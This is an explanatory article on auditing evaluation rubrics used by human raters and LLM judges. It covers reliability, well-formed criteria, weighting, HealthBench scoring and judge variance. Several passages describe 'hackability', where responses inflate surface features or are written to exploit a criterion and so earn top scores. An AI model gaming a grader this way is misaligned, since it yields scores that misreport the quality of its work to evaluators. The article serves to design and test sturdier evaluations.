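# How to audit an evaluation rubric: reliability, well-formed criteria, and stability under rewording

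## What is examined when a rubric is audited

An evaluation rubric is a written set of criteria that people or language models use to score a response, such as a student's essay or a chatbot's answer to a medical question. An audit tests the rubric as a measuring instrument before anyone relies on its scores. It checks whether the criteria make sense as written, how much raters agree when they apply them, and what happens to the scores when the wording changes. It does not assess the quality of the essay or the chatbot.

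### Criteria, weights and totals

Rubrics come from education. *Guiding Learning And Assessment Through Rubrics* (2021) lists the three typical parts of a teacher's rubric: criteria such as "organization", a description of good work on each ("all ideas were presented in a logical order"), and a scoring system that uses either numbers or labels like "novice". *Appropriate Criteria* (2018), a review of rubrics in higher education, treats the descriptions of performance levels as essential, because a list of criteria without them is only a checklist or a rating scale. Many rubrics for language models would not meet that standard, since they consist of yes-or-no items with points attached. AI researchers use the word more loosely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as any structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's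 output.

A holistic rubric yields one overall grade, while an analytic rubric has the rater score each criterion separately and then combines the scores. Teachers can weight the parts of an analytic rubric by importance, as Syracuse University's *Analytic Rubrics* explains, though writing and grading then take longer. Chen and colleagues add a finer type, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a single yes-or-no proposition.

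Separate scores for each criterion show an auditor which criteria have problems. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had a language model score 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on six criteria. On reply length, the model matched the reference label 81% of the time but caught only 14% of the replies that were too long, a failure that a single overall grade would have hidden.

The total score is usually a weighted sum. Let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i, and let vᵢ be 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Some weights can be negative, for things a response should avoid. Then

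score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (sum of the positive weights)

A response that meets every positive criterion and triggers no penalty scores 1.

### A real case: HealthBench

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025. Each of its medical conversations ends with a user's message that a model must answer, and each has its own rubric. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, the work of 262 physicians in 60 countries. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10. A judge, meaning a language model that applies a rubric, scores the answers; people who do the same job are called human raters. HealthBench's standard judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

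Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, show how some of HealthBench's rubrics score their own company's medical assistant. In one conversation, a clinician describes a hemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 if the response fails to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not tell the user to call for help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. If it had opened by telling the user to call for help, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68, because that one omission both lost 10 points and triggered the 10-point deduction.

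Papers differ in how they handle negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to zero before averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) averages the conversation scores with the negative ones left in. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) follows OpenAI's published code and raises only the average to zero if it is negative. Two responses that score −0.12 and 0.68 average 0.34 under the first rule and 0.28 under the other two, even though every verdict is the same.

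### The judge and the rubric are one instrument

A rubric on paper scores nothing. Somebody or something has to apply it, and the scores depend on both. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, write this as a formula:

M(p, x) = J(p, x; r)

Here p is the prompt, x the response, r the rubric and J the judge. An auditor examines the rubric-conditioned judge, which is J paired with r. This pairing produces the scoring function M, which changes if either r or J changes.

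In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 conversations. They split criteria that listed several alternatives or requirements into separate items, then had the same judge grade the same responses again. Scores on the affected conversations fell by up to 15.9 points out of 100, but the ranking of six models under a common judge did not change. The stable ranking is reassuring for choosing the best model, but a drop that large could change whether a model meets a fixed threshold.

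Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping the rubrics and changing the judge. The same HealthBench answers scored 59.9% under the judge Gemma-4-31B and 69.3% under Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, they scored 34.4% under Gemma and 50.2% under Qwen. The researchers could not correct for a judge's leniency by subtracting a constant. Compared with the scores OpenAI published for the same model with GPT-4.1 as the judge, Gemma's were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark but 6.4 points lower on the part that uses only HealthBench's 34 "consensus" criteria, which are general and apply across many conversations.

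When a score changes with the judge, it can be hard to tell whether the new judge is more capable, is biased in another direction, or has its output read differently by the software. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment with the software problem. Pairs of judges debated which of two responses was better, and accuracy rose by as much as 0.317. But the program recorded a vote for response A whenever it could not read a judge's first verdict, and it kept no log of how often this happened, so the paper does not attribute the gain to the debate. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead counts unreadable output as a criterion not met. In a rubric with penalties, that rule would let a bad response escape a penalty whenever the judge's output was unreadable. An auditor therefore has to record the judge's version, prompt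 and settings, and the rule for unreadable verdicts, along with the rubric itself.

### Four questions about one small rubric

Consider an invented shop that accepts returns within 30 days. A customer writes that she bought headphones two weeks ago, gives her order number, and asks to send them back. The shop scores replies to her with this rubric, each criterion either met or not met:

1. The reply states the 30-day limit.
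2. The reply is accurate and polite.
3. The reply does not ask for information already given.
4. The reply is helpful.

Some of these criteria have faults that the audit will find.

An auditor can check four things about this rubric. The first is whether the text is well formed, which the auditor can begin to check by reading the four lines. The second is whether raters agree, which requires several raters, human or automated, to score the same replies. The third is whether scores stay the same under an equivalent rewording. For example, changing criterion 1 to "The reply gives the 30-day limit" should not change any verdict. That is safer than "The reply mentions that returns must arrive within 30 days of purchase", because a careful reader might object that "arrive" and "of purchase" are new conditions. The fourth is whether scores change when the meaning changes. If the auditor replaces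 30 with 14, a reply that gives the limit as 30 days should now fail.

An audit needs all of these checks because a rubric can pass some and fail another. For example, a judge that answers "met" to everything agrees with itself on every run and gives the same answers after any rewording, so only the last check reveals the problem. Roy and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with real rubrics. They audited rubrics from six methods, measuring among other things the agreement between judges and how often a response written to exploit a criterion could earn a high score. No method came first on every measure, and the one with the best agreement was not the most resistant to exploitation.

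### Reliable and wrong

Reliability is how consistent scores are across raters, runs and equivalent wordings. Validity is how well scores reflect the quality they are supposed to measure, and a reliable rubric can still lack it.

Suppose criterion 1 mistakenly says "states the 60-day limit" when the shop's policy sets a 30-day limit. Every rater can apply it easily. They will agree with one another, and their verdicts will stay the same next month or after a light rewording. But they will fail every reply that gives the customer the right limit and pass any that wrongly gives a 60-day one. This error can't be found from agreement statistics, so someone has to check the criterion against the policy.

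*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) points out that a judge may consistently favor a style of response that is unrelated to quality. Longer responses are often suspected of benefiting from this kind of bias. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on medical material, and its HealthBench score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%, while its average answer grew from about 3,250 characters to 5,060. After they adjusted the scores for length, the gain was 4.6 points. The other five points or so could still reflect real improvement, since a longer medical answer may well be more complete, but the raw score alone is not enough to distinguish better advice from more advice.

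Dixit and Hosseini note that having a physician write a criterion may guarantee that it is clinically correct, but not that it measures well. Evidence that a judge agrees with experts also applies only to the criteria on which the agreement was tested. HealthBench's comparison of judges with physicians covers the 34 consensus criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. Of the criteria it used, 85% were each written for a single conversation, so HealthBench's comparison did not cover them.

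### The order of the audit

The audit starts with the rubric's text, including how finely to divide the criteria, because checking it requires no responses and no panel of raters. All the later checks require more resources. *Does the Citation Matter?* sent each criterion to the judge in a separate request, for a total of 41,180 requests in a single pass. Testing one rewording of every criterion, with two runs of each wording, would take four times as many, or 164,720. Physicians' time is even more expensive, and HealthBench's comparison used 60,896 of their verdicts on those 34 criteria alone.

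A second reason is that, by the formula, any edit to r produces a new M. If an auditor collects a thousand verdicts and then has to reword a bad criterion, at least the verdicts on that criterion will describe an instrument that is no longer in use.

The auditor next measures agreement among human raters, then agreement among judges, because interpreting the judges' figure requires the human one. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians who judged the same response against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. A judge that sometimes disagrees with one physician may be doing no worse than a second physician would.

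The auditor next tests rewordings that preserve meaning, then changes that alter it. If verdicts flip when only the wording changes, a flip after a change of meaning is weak evidence that the judge registered the change. With those results, the auditor can work out how much of the variation comes from each source and how many responses and repeat runs are needed for a firm answer. The auditor then repairs the rubric and measures each repaired version again.

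## Checking that each criterion is well formed

The auditor starts by reading the criteria one at a time. Roy and colleagues check that each criterion measures a single behavior, has conditions that do not contradict each other, can be decided from the material the judge receives, gives concrete conditions for high and low scores, and has a clear scope. They have three language models vote pass or fail on each property and use the majority vote. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) give a similar list to the model that writes their rubrics, and add that a rater should be able to interpret each criterion without needing another criterion or its verdict. A person can run the same checks with only the rubric, the task and the judge's prompt.

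### One behavior

Criterion 2 of the headphones rubric, "The reply is accurate and polite", is a compound criterion. It leaves raters to decide how to score a polite reply that gets the policy wrong. Splitting it into two criteria, one for accuracy and one for politeness, fixes this.

The compound version costs agreement even when two raters see exactly the same qualities in every reply. Suppose that 50% of replies are both accurate and polite, 30% are only one of the two, and 20% are neither. One rater demands both qualities and passes 50% of the replies. The other accepts either and passes 80%. They agree on the 50% that have both and the 20% that have neither, so on 70% in all. Two raters with those pass rates would agree on half the replies by chance (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50). Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

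(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

With two separate criteria, these raters would agree on everything, because all of their disagreement came from how they combined the parts.

Adding the words "both are required" would also bring them into agreement, but a reply with only one of the two qualities would then earn nothing, and the verdict would not show which quality it lacked. *RIFT*, a catalog of rubric faults (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), does not count a criterion as compound if it gives separate points for each part or defines the levels of a scale. The next section considers whether dividing criteria more finely also makes scores more accurate.

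### No contradictions

No response can meet a criterion whose conditions contradict each other, such as "The reply is a single sentence and explains the return in a numbered list of steps". The wording doesn't show which condition the shop wanted, so the auditor has to ask. The repaired criterion keeps only that condition, for example "The reply explains the return in a numbered list of steps".

A criterion can also contradict the prompt around it. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) found that some HealthBench criteria include an instruction for the judge to fill in a "criteria_met" field, but the output format Han and Kim used allowed only a score. They made the output instruction the same for all 34 criteria before their main experiment. An auditor who reads the rubric in a spreadsheet will miss this kind of conflict, so it helps to read at least one criterion inside the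 full prompt the judge receives.

### Decidable from what the judge sees

The criterion "The customer gets her refund within five days" depends on what happens after the reply. The repaired version is "The reply tells the customer that refunds take up to five days", which a judge can check by reading the reply.

A criterion can be clear and still leave the judge with nothing to check against. Qi and colleagues give the example of a task to add up 30 invoices, with 10 points for "Totals are correct". Attaching the 30 correct totals and the allowed rounding error fixes this. Similarly, a rubric that requires that "all facts are true" has to specify which claims to check, which sources to use, and how many errors make the response fail.

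Whether a criterion is decidable depends on what the judge is given, and papers differ on this. Roy and colleagues' main definition allows the prompt, the response and any context supplied with them, but the version in their appendix allows only the prompt and response, with no outside knowledge. Attaching the shop's policy would repair "The reply is accurate about returns" under the main definition but not under the appendix version. The judge in *Rubricon* receives only the response and one criterion. It could not apply criterion 3 of the headphones rubric ("does not ask for information already given"), because it would never see the customer's message. The auditor should therefore write down exactly what the judge receives before running this check.

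### Concrete conditions for pass and fail

Words like "clear", "professional" and "sufficiently detailed" leave the standard to the rater. For an email that declines a meeting, Qi and colleagues replace "professional" with visible features: the email declines and suggests another time, it has a greeting and a sign-off, and it contains no insults. (Their version gives 2 points for the decline and the new time together, so it might still fail the check for compound criteria.)

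Replacing "polite" with a check for a greeting and a sign-off can create a new problem. An email can have both and still be rude, and once a model learns that a greeting earns points, it will always write one. Qi and colleagues list this as a separate fault, hackability, in which a response can reach a top score by inflating surface features. A safer repair keeps "polite" in the criterion and adds examples: "The reply is polite. It fails if it blames, mocks or lectures the customer." Qi and colleagues accept a somewhat subjective term if examples anchor it.

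### Clear scope

"The reply mentions the warranty" makes sense as a criterion for a broken product, but the customer with the headphones reported no defect. The repaired version begins "If the customer reports a defect, ...". The rubric then also needs a rule for customers who report none. Suppose the criterion is worth 2 points out of 10, and a reply has earned 4 of the other 8. If the judge marks the criterion as met, the reply scores 6/10, or 0.60. If the judge marks it as not met, the reply scores 4/10, or 0.40. If the judge can mark it as "not applicable" and leave it out of the calculation, the reply scores 4/8, or 0.50. Using "not applicable" is usually the fairest rule, since the score then depends only on the criteria that apply to the reply.

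*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) screened 300 existing rubrics in this way. It removed items that depended on subjective preferences or missing information, or that combined several conditions, and dropped about 6% as ambiguous or unverifiable. Two sets of human labels for the remaining items agreed 90.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.808. This agreement is high, but the screening may explain only part of it, because the annotation teams had already passed an accuracy test and there is no matching figure for the unscreened items.

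### Negated criteria

A criterion can pass all five checks and still cause a judge to make mistakes because it rewards the absence of something. For example, a response fails one of HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria if it asks the user follow-up questions to get more context or states what further information would help. If it does neither, the judge should output "criteria_met = true".

Before their main experiment, Han and Kim tested this criterion on an invented example. The user says that a clinic's directory lists Desk Azure for collecting a printed visit summary, and asks where to go. The good response names the desk, and the bad one is "What desk does your directory name, and what document are you collecting?" Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the bad response asked follow-up questions and should fail, but then output "true", commenting that the criterion was met, "meaning it fails the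 rubric requirement". GPT-6 Luna, on its lowest reasoning setting, also passed the bad response, but it returned only a score, so we can't tell whether it made the same mistake.

Haiku interpreted the response correctly but mixed up "fail" and "met". This is one invented example, so it gives no error rate, but it suggests a quick test. For every negated criterion, the auditor writes one response that plainly meets it and one that plainly doesn't, then checks that the judge gives them different verdicts. It also helps to read the judge's explanation, because a program that stores only the verdict would have recorded Haiku's answer as a normal pass.

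One repair is to write out both outcomes: "Met: the response answers without asking for more information. Not met: the response asks for more information." Another is to reword the criterion as "The response asks the user for more information" and give it a negative weight. The judge then checks whether the response makes that request. Since this creates a penalty, the auditor should also check how the software treats unreadable output.

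### Duplicates and omissions

Once each criterion is sound, the auditor checks them as a set. Qi and colleagues give the example of an essay rubric with 5 points for clear writing, 5 for clarity of prose and 5 for being easy to understand, so that one quality earns 15 points. To find duplicates, the auditor can imagine deleting a criterion and ask whether the rubric would stop assessing anything. Roy and colleagues use a stricter test, merging two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. Criteria that merely depend on each other should stay separate. For example, a file has to be valid JSON, a common data format, before it can contain the right fields, but a valid file can still have the wrong fields.

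Omissions are harder to spot because they leave nothing to read. The auditor should list the task's requirements before rereading the rubric, then look for a criterion that covers each one. The customer wants to know whether she can return her headphones and how. No criterion covers either point, except perhaps "helpful". The reply "Our limit is 30 days. Thank you for your message!" states the limit and contains no false statements, rudeness or requests, so it meets three of the four criteria without answering her questions.

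Tkachenko and colleagues automate this search. A model splits the task into separate requirements and marks each as covered, partly covered or uncovered. They then test the rubric on two kinds of made-up response. One has deliberate flaws that the rubric may overlook, and the other is written to satisfy every criterion. A second model, which is given the task and the response but not the rubric, lists what is wrong or missing, and anything relevant that the rubric lacks becomes a new criterion. A person can do the same by hand. The second kind of response is especially useful because it shows the result of doing everything the rubric rewards and nothing more.

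### Weights

To set weights sensibly, the auditor needs to know which criteria matter most. One measure is the content validity ratio, or CVR. Each of N experts says whether a criterion is essential to the task, and nₑ of them say yes:

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

If four of five experts call a criterion essential, its CVR is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. The scale runs from −1, when no expert thinks the criterion essential, to 1, when all do. Qi and colleagues treat a criterion as core if its CVR is above zero. With five experts, one person changing their answer can move the CVR from 0.2 to −0.2, so that the criterion no longer counts as core.

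A second measure is failure score retention, the share of the score that a response keeps if it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. If the weights are positive and add up to W, a response that fails only criterion i keeps 1 − wᵢ/W of the score. For example, if a rubric has three core criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that fails only the last one keeps 80% of the score, even though the experts called that criterion essential. As an example of a poorly weighted rubric, Qi and colleagues describe one for a decision memo, which gives 5 points for the filename, 5 for reporting a certain number, 5 for clear headings and 1 for the right recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15 out of 16, or 94%.

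Qi and colleagues compared weights with CVRs in 48 rubrics and found that 10 gave more weight to the less essential criteria. But the "experts" behind the CVRs were five versions of GPT-5.5, each with a one-line profile such as "EMS medical director" or "documentation auditor". The profiles were based on the task, not the rubric, so the rubric didn't shape the panel. Still, five profiles of one model are likely to share its blind spots. If a real expert wrote the weights, a conflict with this panel is a reason to ask that expert about them, since the expert may be right.

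### The headphones rubric, repaired

This table applies the checks to the shop's rubric. The weights are new.

| Original criterion | Problem | Repaired criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply states the 30-day limit. | Clear, but she did not ask for it | Unchanged | 1 |
| The reply is accurate and polite. | Compound; no policy to check against; "polite" has no examples | The reply tells the customer that she can return the headphones. | 4 |
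| | | The reply is polite. It fails if it blames, mocks or lectures the customer. | 1 |
| The reply does not ask for information already given. | Negated; unclear what counts as "given" | Met: the reply does not ask for the order number. Not met: it asks for the order number. | 1 |
| The reply is helpful. | Subjective; overlaps with the others | The reply tells the customer how to get a return label. | 3 |

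Some of these repairs are judgment calls. A good reply could leave out the 30-day limit, since a customer who bought the headphones two weeks ago is within it. If the shop wants every customer to hear the limit, the criterion requiring it can stay with a low weight. Otherwise it should be removed, because it would penalize a reply that fully answers her question. Criterion 3 was unclear because "two weeks ago" is an approximate date, and raters could disagree about whether a reply may ask for the exact one. The repaired version settles this by naming only the order number.

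The repair to "accurate" also narrows the criterion from every statement in the reply to whether she can return the headphones. A reply with a made-up 24-hour refund would now pass. If the shop wants to catch such errors, it can attach its policy and add the criterion "Nothing in the reply contradicts the attached policy".

The weights matter most when failures occur together. A reply that wrongly refuses the return will also fail to explain how to get a label. If all five criteria had equal weight, it could still keep 60% of the score, but with the weights in the table it keeps at most 30%. Calculating the retained score for one failure at a time makes the new weights look more lenient than they are, because failing only the first of those two criteria would leave 60%.

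### Nine faults, and how well software finds them

Qi and colleagues built their catalog from 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. Three experts annotated each rubric. In the first round, they wrote free-form criticisms, from which GPT-5.2 generated candidate categories. The experts revised the categories over four rounds, until no new ones appeared.

An early version listed eight faults. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 87% of labels, with an average kappa of 0.64. Kappa was 0.86 for rubrics that give nearly the same score to good and bad responses, but only 0.54 for compound criteria, even though raw agreement on compound criteria was also about 87%. If trained annotators have trouble agreeing on which rubrics contain compound criteria, a single auditor's list of faults is provisional, and it is worth having a second person check it.

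The current version lists nine faults. It splits the old category "misaligned or rigid" into two, drops the category about similar scores, and adds one about weights. Qi and colleagues group the first three faults in the table under reliability and the other six under content validity (how well the criteria match what the task requires).

| Fault | What is wrong | Effect when injected |
|---|---|---|
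| Subjective language | Evaluative words with no objective anchor | Slightly lower relevance |
| Ungrounded verification | A factual check with no reference, source or procedure | Almost none (largest change 0.32) |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one criterion | 3.9 fewer criteria; higher relevance (+1.50) |
| Missing criteria | No criterion for something the task requires | 7.3 fewer criteria |
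| Rigid | Stricter or narrower than the task | Lower CVR (−2.04) |
| Redundant criteria | Two or more criteria for one behavior | 7.3 more criteria |
| Hackability | Surface features can earn a top score | Lower CVR (−2.83) |
| Misaligned | Wrong objective or a false assumption | Lower CVR (−1.85) |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points outweigh the core requirement | Tested separately |

The last column comes from an experiment in which Qi and colleagues injected 720 known faults into 60 expert rubrics for office work and command-line programming tasks. To create a rigid criterion, for example, a model added an exact format or method that the task did not require. They measured 17 signals for each rubric, including the average CVR, the number of criteria and how relevant the simulated experts found each criterion. The signed decimals in the table, and the 0.32, are changes in standard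 deviations when the researchers aimed to corrupt half of the criteria. CVR fell by similar amounts for the rigid, hackable and misaligned rubrics with a separate panel of three models from Anthropic and Google, so those results do not depend on GPT-5.5 alone.

A classifier using the 17 signals named the right fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a language model that read the rubric and named the fault directly. The classifier had an easier task because it worked from the differences between each damaged rubric and its clean parent, which make it easy to notice, for example, that seven criteria have disappeared. The language model saw only the damaged rubric and could also answer that nothing was wrong. An auditor who receives a rubric for the first time has no clean version to compare it with either, so 56.7% is the more realistic guide. The classifier's method suits a later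 stage, when the auditor has edited a rubric and wants to know whether the edit introduced a fault.

Merging criteria made them look more relevant, perhaps because a criterion with two requirements has two chances to seem important. A team that selects rubrics by their average relevance would therefore favor compound criteria, the fault that reduced the two raters' agreement. Ungrounded verification hardly changed relevance, however many criteria the researchers corrupted. "Totals are correct" sounds essential to any panel, and only someone who tries to grade with it notices that the criterion doesn't give the correct totals.

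Results on real rubrics were also mixed. The researchers had GPT-5.2 label 50 rubrics using the eight-fault version and compared its labels with experts' labels using F1, which combines the share of flagged rubrics that have the fault with the share of faulty rubrics that the model flags. F1 was 0.86 for subjective language, 0.44 for ungrounded verification and zero for hackability. Even the 0.86 is less impressive than it looks, because a program that flags every rubric gets an F1 of 0.84 if about 73% of the rubrics contain a fault.

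There is some evidence that these faults affect results. Across two sets of model-written rubrics, the average number of faults was 3.66 when the judge's preference differed from people's and 3.15 when they matched. The correlation was only 0.16, so the number of faults is a weak predictor of how any one rubric will perform.

### Rubrics written by models

Language models now write many rubrics. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how much this matters. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses with a known human preference and had people write a short rubric for each task without seeing the responses. Seven judges then chose the better response, first with their own rubrics and then with the human ones. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 82.9%, and the seven judges gained between 22 and 28 points.

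The researchers chose difficult pairs, and in many of them the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs. But sampling more model-written rubrics did not close it. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.0% with its own rubrics and 75.4% with just two human criteria per task.

One of their examples shows what the models left out. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards a response that asks for the missing rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that asks for the rate fails and one that assumes 3% passes. Each criterion in the model's rubric might pass the five text checks, because the fault is an omission, which the auditor can find only by thinking about the task.

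Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. They call the second figure a hallucination rate, which seems too harsh, because people's rubrics differ too. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators who independently wrote rubrics for the same cases averaged 10.7 items, and any two of them differed by 3.6 items on average. In one case, annotators with different rubrics gave scores ranging from 0% to 100%. An unmatched criterion may be useless, or that particular writer may not have thought of it.

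Studies disagree on whether human or model-written rubrics are more often too strict. Zhang and colleagues rated 12.8% of model-written criteria as extremely rigid, compared with 7.7% of human ones. Qi and colleagues found the reverse, with 63.2% of human rubrics misaligned or rigid, compared with 20.0% of model-written ones. But Zhang and colleagues counted criteria, whereas Qi and colleagues counted whole rubrics, and a senior reviewer had removed non-essential items from the human rubrics in *RubricBench*. Experts without such a reviewer may well ask for too much. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) notes that the expert rubrics in one finance benchmark list many facts that the query does not request. Qi and colleagues found most other faults less often in human rubrics, including compound criteria (26.3%, compared with 60.0% of model-written rubrics) and subjective language (52.6%, compared with 86.7%).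 But human rubrics more often lacked a criterion for something the task required (47.4%, compared with 36.7%), and slightly more of them had redundant criteria (26.3%, compared with 23.3%). *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that model-written medical rubrics lacked the fine clinical detail of HealthBench's. An auditor would do well to look first for vague and compound criteria in a model's rubric and for unnecessary demands in an expert's, and to check both for omissions.

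The gap in accuracy may already be closing. On the same benchmark, one judge was 24.1 points less accurate with its own rubrics than with human rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) presents a method that brought the judge to within 0.3 points of its accuracy with human rubrics. Human rubrics were still better on safety questions, such as when a model should refuse.

Even with human-written rubrics, the best judge in *RubricBench* was wrong on about 15% of pairs. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one response lacked it but chose that response anyway because its explanation was better. In another case, both responses met every criterion, and the judge made up an extra one to break the tie. An auditor could have prevented the second error by noticing that the rubric had no rule for ties, but could have found the first only by having a judge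 apply the rubric to real responses.

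## Deciding how finely to divide criteria

Splitting "The reply is accurate and polite" into two criteria removed a disagreement between raters. An auditor could divide further, replacing "The reply is polite" with separate criteria about blaming, mocking and lecturing the customer. The usual advice is to make every criterion atomic, so that it covers only one thing. But each division can also change the weights, take a question out of its context and add the cost of another verdict.

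### Three operations called decomposition

Papers use the word "decomposition" for three different operations:

- Dividing a criterion: one criterion becomes several, as with "accurate and polite".
- Dividing the response: the judge lists the claims in a reply, such as "the limit is 30 days" and "refunds take five days", and checks each one.
- Scoring criteria in separate calls: the judge receives one criterion at a time instead of the whole rubric.

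A team can do any of these without the others. For example, a judge can score four compound criteria in four separate calls. An experiment on one operation is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

Fairly good evidence supports judging each criterion in a separate call. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared one call per criterion with one call for the whole rubric on medical and scientific questions. The single call was less accurate in seven of eight settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. The smaller judge (3 billion parameters) passed more criteria when given them all at once, especially those in the early and middle parts of the rubric. The larger judge (20 billion) changed much less, so separate calls may matter less with a strong judge.

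*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites the halo effect as one reason for separate calls. In this effect, a rater's overall impression influences the scores for individual qualities. People show it too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in essay scoring as the residual correlation between scores for different traits. On one set of essays, the correlation was 0.19 for the median LLM judge and 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters.

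*RubricEval* (2026) notes that scoring each criterion in a separate call is slower and more expensive. For HealthBench, it takes almost ten times as many calls as scoring whole rubrics, and dividing every criterion into three would triple that number.

### What dividing a criterion gains

An atomic criterion covers one quality, so the judge has a simpler question to answer. Malaquias et al. (2026) argue in *Prosa* that a single overall score requires a strong judge, because the judge has to combine many qualities into one number. Atomic criteria also make it easier to trace an error to a specific quality.

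Dividing a criterion adds less clarity if the judge's prompt already includes a rule for combining the parts. In the prompt that Zhang, Li and colleagues used, a criterion with several parts counts as met only if the response meets all of them.

Dividing a criterion also allows partial credit, as does keeping it whole and adding a middle level such as "partly met". *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement between judges and people was about 20 percentage points higher with two levels than with three. Some of that gap arises simply because a third option gives raters another way to disagree. Still, dividing the criterion into two yes-or-no criteria avoids having to define a middle level.

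Research in education supports a milder version of the advice. *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007) reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by examples, rater training or both. An analytic rubric for essays might have one criterion for organization and another for evidence, each with several levels. This evidence supports replacing one overall grade with several criteria, but it does not show that dividing "organization" into ten yes-or-no items would help further.

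The other features on their list may matter as much as how finely criteria are divided. *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds* had raters compare children's texts with example texts, and their scores varied less between raters than with holistic or analytic scoring. An auditor with a vague criterion could therefore try adding examples before splitting it.

### Weights after a division

Suppose a rubric has four criteria worth one point each, and the auditor divides one of them into three parts, also worth one point each. The total rises from 4 points to 6, and the divided topic's share rises from 25% to 50%. A response that fails all three parts and meets the other criteria used to score 3/4, or 75%. It now scores 3/6, or 50%, even though graders judge the same response the same way.

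To prevent this, the auditor can divide the original weight among the parts. If criterion i has weight wᵢ and k equally important parts, each part gets wᵢ/k. Here each part gets 1/3 of a point, and the response that fails the whole topic scores 3/4 again. If one part matters more, it can have a larger share, as long as the weights of the parts add up to wᵢ.

Rescaling preserves the topic's share, but scores for partial success can still change. A response that meets two of the three parts now scores (3 + 2/3)/4, or about 92%. Before the split, it scored 75% if the criterion required all three parts and 100% if any one part was enough. So dividing an "and" criterion makes the rubric more lenient, and dividing an "or" criterion makes it stricter. The latter may partly explain why scores fell when Dixit and Hosseini split criteria in HealthBench Professional, since some of those criteria listed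 alternatives.

Lists of examples cause a similar problem. The prompt from Zhang, Li and colleagues describes a criterion about the side effects of iron supplements, "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". An answer that mentions only cramps meets this criterion. If an auditor made each example a separate criterion, the same answer would fail all three.

### Parts that pass together

If the three parts always pass or fail together, a reader can infer the other two verdicts from any one of them, so three "met" verdicts are no more evidence that a response is good than one.

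Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, give a formula that shows the effect. They consider a judge that compares two responses by adding up verdicts on m criteria. If the criteria have equal weights and are equally informative, the probability that the judge prefers the worse response is at most

exp(−(μ² / 2σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

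Here μ measures how strongly each verdict points toward the better response on average, σ² is the variance of each criterion's errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. The fraction m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) is the effective number of criteria. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and three criteria count as three. If ρ is 0.5, three criteria count as 1.5, and 20 count as only 1.9. If the verdicts are always identical, ρ is 1 and three criteria count as one.

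When a criterion is split into parts that always match, the extra verdicts add no information, even if the weights are rescaled. If an auditor scores 100 replies on three such parts, agreement statistics that treat the 300 verdicts as separate observations will look too precise.

Shen and colleagues also propose a way to reduce the weights of correlated criteria automatically. They estimate Σ, the covariance matrix of the criteria's verdicts, and set the weights in proportion to Σ^(−1/2) times a vector of ones. In the example above, suppose the three parts almost always match, the other three criteria vary independently, and all six have equal variance. Each part then gets about 0.58 times the weight of an ordinary criterion, so the topic makes up 1.73/4.73, or 37%, of the score. That is better than 50%, but an auditor who knows the topic should count for 25% can set the weights by hand.

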